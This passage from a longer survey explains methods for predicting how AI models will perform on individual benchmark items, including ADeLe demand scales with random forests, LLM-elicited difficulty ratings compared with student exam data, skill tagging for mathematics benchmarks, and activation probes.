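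The descriptions may also not be enough. All the questions in a dataset share one description, so the map has just 22 examples of how descriptions relate to general difficulty. With 4,096 weights, it could fit those 22 difficulty levels almost perfectly without learning anything that applies to a 23rd dataset. A straightforward test would be to fit the global map on 21 datasets, predict the remaining one, and repeat until each dataset has been left out once.

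### Asking a language model instead

A large language model's training text describes far more benchmarks than any response matrix contains, so the model might supply the missing information. A Stanford group's contest, described in AIMS's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition at NeurIPS 2026*, publicly tested this idea. Entrants had to predict AI systems' results on hidden benchmarks, at first without seeing any of a system's answers.

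Shan and colleagues entered a predictor that prompts Claude Opus 5.5 to estimate the share of questions a system will get right. The prompt contains the system's name, developer and release date, up to eight sample questions from the benchmark, and eight examples of other systems' measured accuracy. The predictor then moves the estimate a quarter of the way towards 50%, so an estimate of 90% becomes 80%.

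The contest used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the mark. Predicting 0.5 every time scores 0.25. If a system gets 80% of the questions right, the best constant prediction is 0.8, which scores 0.16. In five trial runs on seven hidden benchmarks, the predictor averaged 0.199 before it had seen any answers, with a 90% interval from 0.166 to 0.227. It scored better than the constant 0.5 prediction in 33 of 39 system-benchmark pairs.

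This gain came from a single probability per system and benchmark, which did not distinguish between questions. When Shan and colleagues asked language models to rate the difficulty of individual questions, the results were much weaker. On four of five large benchmarks, the estimates explained 69% to 91% of the differences between systems but only 7% to 42% of the differences between questions. The exception was a test of factual recall. The same contrast had appeared earlier in C-MIRT, which used a completely different method.

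Most of the useful information in the prompt came from the system's name. In a sample of 71 cases, the typical error was 14 points with the full prompt, 21 points without the system's identity, and 22 points for guessing 50%. Claude could infer very little about how high the scores on a benchmark would be from eight sample questions alone.

Claude's knowledge of names also has limits. Most of the tests used systems and benchmarks from before its training cutoff, so it may have read about some of the results. On eight benchmarks released after the cutoff, it ordered only 2 percentage points more pairs of systems correctly than ranking by release date did (90% interval −1 to 6). In a simulation on eight other benchmarks that Shan and colleagues had not used in development, its estimates improved the predictions on five and worsened them on three, with almost no difference on average.

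## Describing items by the abilities they demand

Text embeddings transfer poorly to a new benchmark, partly because their numbers have no fixed meaning. An alternative is to describe each item by features that mean the same thing in every benchmark, such as how much logical reasoning it requires. A law question and an algebra problem share little wording, but they may require similar amounts of logical reasoning. If they do, models' answers to the algebra problem can help predict which models will solve the law question.

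### ADeLe: eighteen scales and a language model to apply them

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) developed ADeLe (annotated demand levels), the best-known system of this kind, in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. *Lost in Benchmarks?* is by a different group, Zhou, Huang and colleagues.

ADeLe has 18 rubrics, each describing one kind of demand an item can make. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and modelling other people's minds. Five cover knowledge of the natural, applied, formal and social sciences, and of everyday life. The remaining two, volume and atypicality, cover things that make an item harder without requiring more ability. Volume reflects how long a competent person would need to read and finish the item, and atypicality reflects how unlikely it is that the item has appeared on the internet or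 in textbooks.

Each rubric defines levels from 0 (no demand) to 5+, with three example items per level. As a rule of thumb, about one person in 10^(l−1) can solve an item of level l, or one in ten at level 2 and one in a thousand at level 4. Every rubric uses this rule, which is meant to make levels comparable across rubrics. For knowledge, levels 1 to 5 correspond roughly to elementary school, middle school, high school, undergraduate and graduate study.

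GPT-4o assigns the levels. Each prompt gives it one item and one rubric, and it reasons step by step before answering with a whole number from 0 to 5. There are 18 rubrics, so rating all 16,108 items took 289,944 prompts. The items come from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro, olympiad mathematics, chemistry problems and law school admission tests.

A nineteenth number, unguessability, is the percentage chance of getting the item wrong by guessing. It is 75 for a question with four options and close to 100 for most open questions.

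Zhou and colleagues started with 21,996 items and removed 27% of them. They removed most of these because GPT-4o had rated them as ambiguous, subjective or having a wrong answer key, or because two language models disagreed when marking GPT-4o's answer. The remaining data are cleaner than an ordinary benchmark and probably easier to predict. Removing the items with disputed marks may also help explain why GPT-4o was the most predictable model in the study.

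### From demand levels to a probability

ADeLe measures a model's abilities on the same scales. To find its ability in natural science, for example, Zhou and colleagues take the items on which no other demand is higher than the natural-science demand. They calculate the share that the model solved at each level and fit a falling logistic curve. The ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50%, which is 4.3 for Llama 3.1 405B. This ability depends only on the model's own answers, whereas an IRT ability can change when other models are added to the table.

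Zhou and colleagues illustrate the idea with a model that has four abilities, (1, 2, 4, 2), and an item with demands (0, 4, 1, 0). They predict failure because the second ability is too low. The logistic function turns each gap between ability and demand into a probability:

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's ability | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Item's demand | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
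| Ability minus demand | 1 | −2 | 3 | 2 |
| Probability from this gap alone | 0.73 | 0.12 | 0.95 | 0.88 |

The overall prediction depends on how we combine the four probabilities. Their average is 0.67 and their geometric mean is 0.52. Both are above 0.5, so both predict success. Taking the minimum, which uses only the weakest ability, predicts failure. Multidimensional IRT works more like an average because it adds up the contributions of the abilities, so a strength can make up for a weakness.

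Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) tested several such averages over all 18 gaps and the chance of guessing right, in the supplement to the *Nature* version of *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. The best was a compromise between the ordinary and geometric means, which had an AUC of 0.757 and gave probabilities that were off by about 11 points on average. Averaging 19 numbers dilutes the effect of a single weakness, even one severe enough to make the model fail. If one number is 0.12 and the others are all 0.95, even the geometric mean is 0.85.

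For their main results, Zhou and colleagues learn the rule from data by training a random forest for each model, with the item's 19 numbers as inputs and the model's marks as outcomes. A random forest averages many decision trees, each a series of yes/no tests such as "is the quantitative demand above 3?". A tree can learn that success is rare whenever the second demand is 4 or more, however low the other demands are. Training takes about four seconds per model on a laptop chip.

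### New items, new tasks and new benchmarks

Zhou and colleagues tested the random forests on 15 models: six from OpenAI (ranging from the old Babbage-002 to o1), five sizes of Llama 3, and four small models distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. They compared these forests with two predictors that work from the question's text. One is a random forest that uses text embeddings, and the other is a copy of Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned to predict success.

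The table gives AUC followed by expected calibration error (ECE), which measures how closely the predicted probabilities match how often the model answers correctly. Computing ECE involves sorting the predictions into ten bins by probability and comparing the average prediction in each bin with the share of correct answers. An ECE of 0.04 means the two differ by 4 percentage points on average. Both measures are averaged over the 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones.

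| What the predictor had not seen | Demand levels | Text embeddings | Fine-tuned Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| The item | 0.839 / 0.011 | 0.805 / 0.032 | 0.840 / 0.043 |
| The whole task | 0.810 / 0.022 | 0.740 / 0.047 | 0.788 / 0.075 |
| The whole benchmark | 0.747 / 0.037 | 0.480 / 0.114 | 0.692 / 0.121 |

For new items from familiar tasks, predictions based on demand levels rank the items no better than predictions from fine-tuning, though their probabilities are more accurate. Demand levels give better rankings when the whole task or benchmark is new.

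The embedding result is weak evidence about the item maps described earlier, because the embeddings here are averages of GloVe word vectors, a 2014 technique that ignores word order. The AUC of 0.480 may also be partly an artefact. Leaving out a hard benchmark raises the average score in the remaining training data, so a predictor that falls back on that average gives hard benchmarks slightly higher probabilities of success than easy ones. If the AUC was computed over all the left-out benchmarks together, this effect alone could push it below 0.5.

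Each model has its own predictor, so these AUCs measure how well the predictor ranks items for a single model. They don't show whether ADeLe can predict which of two models will solve a given item. Each AUC also pools items from benchmarks of very different difficulty. The only simple baseline in the paper is the model's overall average, which has an AUC of 0.5. For new items, a fairer baseline would be the model's average on each task.

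That objection is weaker for new benchmarks, because no predictor can look up the average score on a benchmark it has never seen. A text-based item map tends to misjudge how hard a new benchmark is compared with the others, so demand levels are useful if they can show this. C-MIRT's item-ranking AUC was close to 0.5 on unfamiliar groups of items, but the comparison is unfair because C-MIRT learned from a single group and had to rank the items within another.

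The low ECE doesn't guarantee an accurate prediction of the average score on any one benchmark. Suppose a predictor gives every item on two equally large new benchmarks a probability of 0.6, and the model scores 40% on one and 80% on the other. Across both benchmarks, 60% of the answers are correct, so the ECE is zero, although each predicted average is 20 points off. The calibration plots for new items pool all 16,108 items in this way. Reporting the error separately for each left-out benchmark would show whether such mistakes are common.

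#### Reasoning models are harder to predict

The averages combine very different results for different kinds of model. For GPT-4o, the AUC of the demand levels fell only from 0.882 on new items to 0.826 on new benchmarks. For o1, which generates a long chain of reasoning before it answers, it fell from 0.853 to 0.710. The fine-tuned Llama reached 0.704 for o1 on new benchmarks, so the demand levels had almost no advantage there. They also had almost no advantage for the largest distilled reasoning model, at 0.703 against 0.696.

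Zhou and colleagues blame gaps in the data. Their benchmarks cover different combinations of demands, so leaving out a benchmark can remove the only examples of a combination. The data also contain few items so hard that the best models fail them. Both explanations are plausible, and adding more varied and difficult items might fix the problem. But today's leading models reason before answering, as o1 does, so the figures for o1 are a better guide to current performance than those for GPT-4o.

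### How much comes from guessability, length and familiarity

Unguessability, volume and atypicality describe how an item is built and how familiar it is, and say nothing about what ability it tests. The *Nature* supplement reports how well the random forests do with these three features alone, and with various other subsets:

| Features used | New items | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
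| All 19 | 0.839 | 0.810 | 0.747 |
| Unguessability, volume and atypicality | 0.742 | 0.701 | 0.644 |
| The other 16 | 0.827 | 0.798 | 0.731 |
| The six most important | 0.811 | 0.784 | 0.742 |

Three features that don't measure reasoning or knowledge achieve 71% of the full feature set's gain in AUC over guessing on new items, and 58% on new benchmarks. Yet removing them lowers the AUC by at most 0.016, because the reasoning scales contain much of the same information. An item that takes a long time usually requires more reasoning too.

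We therefore can't divide the accuracy neatly into a part due to ability and a part due to format. The 16 other features add about 0.10 to what the three achieve alone, which is the clearest evidence that the ability and knowledge scales make their own contribution. For o1 on new benchmarks, the three features alone reach only 0.598.

Six features predict performance on new benchmarks nearly as well as 19. They are unguessability, knowledge of formal sciences, abstraction, logical reasoning, identifying relevant information, and recognizing the limits of one's own knowledge. Zhou and colleagues chose them using the same data, and the ranking of features differs between model families, so a different six might work best on another collection.

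### Objections to the scales

People wrote the rubrics, so the scales may reflect what people find hard rather than what makes language models fail. Zhou and colleagues accept that any list of abilities depends on culture, and they invite others to extend theirs. They also argue that extracting dimensions from models' answers is no safer, because the result depends on which models are included. One factor analysis of language models found three factors, and another found only one a few months later.

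Two older lists did worse on new benchmarks than ADeLe's best six features, which reached an AUC of 0.742. Bloom's taxonomy, whose six levels teachers use to classify learning goals, reached 0.582, and Miller and Tang's list of six kinds of task that people give to language models reached 0.558. ADeLe's six features were picked after the results were known, but even allowing for that, the choice of scales clearly matters.

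Only a rule of thumb linked levels to the share of people who can solve an item. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) tries to base that link on recorded human results. It uses a language model to adjust the results for who took the test, estimates the share of the world's population that would solve each item, and converts that share into a level on a logarithmic scale. This would make the levels a more meaningful measure of difficulty for people, but it would not necessarily improve predictions about models.

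#### Errors by the annotator

GPT-4o sometimes assigns the wrong level. To check its ratings, five of the authors rated 50 items for each rubric, with three people per item, and settled large disagreements by discussion. GPT-4o's agreement with them averaged 0.86 on an index where anything above 0.7 normally counts as good. Some errors were still large. For example, GPT-4o gave a biology question about the results of fertilization a 4 for knowledge of applied sciences, while the human raters gave it a 0.

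Zhou and colleagues argue that the method does not depend on a particular annotator. When DeepSeek-V3 assigned the levels, the AUC on new benchmarks was 0.739, almost the same as with GPT-4o. With the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, it was 0.714. Shuffling the answer options also barely changed GPT-4o's ratings. They add that annotation errors are noise, so the predictions should improve as annotators get better.

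Consistent rating errors, unlike random ones, can be harmless to a predictor. If GPT-4o always rated biology questions as applied science, the random forest would learn how each model does on items with that rating. For the same reason, good predictions don't prove that a scale measures what its name suggests.

#### Few models

Fifteen models from three sources are a small sample, and the newest date from around the start of 2025. The scales also do not go high enough. The best of these models succeeded fairly often even at level 5, and there are few good items at that level. Zhou and colleagues propose a second set of rubrics, from 5 to 10+, for items that the present ones rate 5+.

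Their main reply is that the number of models matters less than it would in IRT, because each predictor learns from one model's answers. As a result, every new model has to answer thousands of items. A reduced set of 6,179 gives nearly the same ability profiles, but *tinyBenchmarks* needs only 100 answers per benchmark because it also uses information from other models. Using other models' answers did not help in this case, where a single random forest trained on all 15 models' answers, with the model's identity as an extra input, reached 0.735 on new benchmarks. It may help for a model with few answers, which this test did not cover.

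### Tagging mathematics items with skills

A simpler description records whether an item needs an ability, but not at what level. *Beyond Scores*, the study of mathematics benchmarks mentioned earlier, uses 35 such tags. They cover areas of knowledge, such as algebra or geometry, and mental processes, such as multi-step problem solving. A language model proposed the abilities and tagged the items. Experts reviewed the full list of abilities and spot-checked 10% of the tagging.

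The study then estimates each of 41 models' ability on each tag, on a scale from 0 to 1. For every tag an item carries, the study subtracts the item's difficulty from the model's ability and multiplies the result by the item's discrimination. A small neural network turns these numbers into a predicted chance of success. Its weights are all zero or positive, so a higher ability can never lower that chance.

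For new items, the study sets every difficulty to 0.5 and every discrimination to 1, so two new items with the same tags get the same prediction. Even so, the average item-ranking AUC was above 0.81 for new items from the same benchmark. Across benchmarks, the paper's body reports a range of 0.77 to 0.81, but its abstract reports a maximum of 0.86.

A predictor can rank items this well with difficulty held constant probably because the tags themselves carry information about difficulty. For example, if a model has an ability of 0.8 in algebra and 0.4 in multi-step problem solving, an item tagged only with algebra contributes 0.3 to the network. An item with both tags contributes 0.3 and −0.1, so the model's predicted chance of success on it is lower. If most models have low estimates for multi-step problem solving, that tag marks an item as hard for nearly all of them.

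The result shows that a list of required skills can identify hard items in mathematics. It doesn't show that the models' individual profiles matter, because an average success rate for each tag, shared by all models, might rank the items almost as well. The published baselines don't test this, since each one gives a model either the same score on every item or random scores. AUCs for ranking models would help, but the study reports AUC only within each model.

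The narrow domain also makes the task easier, since a tag such as "algebra" covers similar problems in all three benchmarks. For other subjects, the researchers wrote new lists of 27 abilities for physics, 58 for chemistry and 12 for computer science, and fitted each subject separately, with AUCs of 0.77 to 0.79. They did not predict chemistry results from mathematics, and the algebra tags would be useless for a law benchmark. Rare tags are a problem even within mathematics, since only 19 of the 35 tags had more than ten items in all three benchmarks.

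### Asking a language model how hard an item is

If a language model can rate 18 demands, it may be simpler to ask it for a single rating of difficulty. Zhou and colleagues tried this by asking GPT-4o how difficult it thought each item was, on a scale from 1 to 5. With that rating as its only input, the random forest had an AUC of 0.729 on new items, well below the 0.839 for the full set of features. The gap was much smaller on new benchmarks, at 0.699 against 0.747. (The captions of the two tables for new tasks and new benchmarks appear to be swapped, but the ADeLe figures quoted in them show which is which.)

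One number from a simple prompt therefore did slightly better on new benchmarks than the fine-tuned Llama. Compared with all 19 features, it did slightly better for the largest distilled reasoning model (0.710 against 0.703) but far worse for GPT-4o (0.733 against 0.826).

#### Ratings of exam questions

Results on real exams are less encouraging. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, gave more than 20 language models exam questions with their correct answers and asked them to rate how hard each question is for students. The questions came from the US medical licensing exam, Cambridge English reading tests, and the reading and mathematics parts of the SAT, a college admission test. Their difficulty for people was already known from real test takers' answers.

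Li and colleagues compared the two orders with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if they match perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation averaged 0.28, and was highest for SAT mathematics (0.41) and lowest for the medical exam (0.13). GPT-4.1 did best, at 0.44, while the newer GPT-5 reached only 0.34. The models rated most questions as too easy and bunched their ratings closely together.

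Asking the models to imagine weak, average or strong students had erratic effects, but averaging the ratings from all these prompts raised the mean correlation to 0.35. The models agreed with each other more than with the students' results, so combining many models would not remove the error they share.

The two sets of results are consistent because the tests compared different ranges of questions. GPT-4o's ratings covered 63 tasks, from simple date arithmetic to olympiad mathematics, and it is fairly easy to see that the olympiad problems are harder. Li and colleagues compared questions within a single exam, which are much more alike. The difficulty ratings that Shan and colleagues collected were similarly weak at separating questions from the same benchmark.

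#### Hard for people and hard for models

A rating can also fail because it measures the wrong thing. Li and colleagues separated three quantities that people often call "difficulty": how often students miss an item, how often language models miss it, and how hard a language model rates it. They estimated the second by fitting a Rasch model to the language models' answers.

Difficulty for models matched difficulty for students even less closely than the ratings did. The models easily answered many questions that students often missed. A medical student may have forgotten a rare drug interaction that appears many times in a model's training text. Predicting benchmark results requires knowing how hard the items are for models, so even a perfect estimate of human difficulty could rank them badly.

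ADeLe has the same weakness in principle, because its levels refer to what people can do. The random forest reduces this weakness by learning from the model's own scores how much each demand matters. The atypicality level also helps, because it can lower the predicted difficulty of a question that is hard for people but common in textbooks.

Li and colleagues also checked whether a model's ratings predicted its own mistakes on these exams. The AUC was close to 0.5, which is chance level, so a model's rating of an exam question is poor evidence of whether that model will get it right.

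### Reading the model's activations

No description of an item can capture everything that determines whether a model will answer it correctly. Two questions asking for the populations of different small towns would get the same demand levels, but a model may have learned one figure and not the other. Information about which figure it learned has to come from the model itself, and may be present before the model starts its answer.

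*No Answer Needed* (2025) predicts whether a model will answer a question correctly from its activations, the numbers that its layers compute while it reads the question. A probe, which is a simple linear classifier, takes these numbers and outputs the chance that the answer will be correct. It learns from questions whose answers have already been graded. A probe trained on one set of factual questions also predicted success on other factual datasets, so it had learned more than the subject matter of its training questions. Li and colleagues got near-chance results from ratings in words, so a model's activations may contain a signal that its stated opinions lack.

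The probes did much worse on mathematics. A likely reason is that the model either has a fact or lacks it by the time it has read the question, but success on a mathematics problem depends on steps it has yet to take. Its activations before the first step may not show whether it will make a mistake in a later one.

Unlike item features, probes also require running the target model on every new question and reading its internal activations, so outside evaluators can't use them on most closed models. Processing a question takes much less compute than generating a long answer, so a probe could still save money by flagging questions to pass to a stronger model. But it can't predict how a model will do on an item until someone has run the model on that item.
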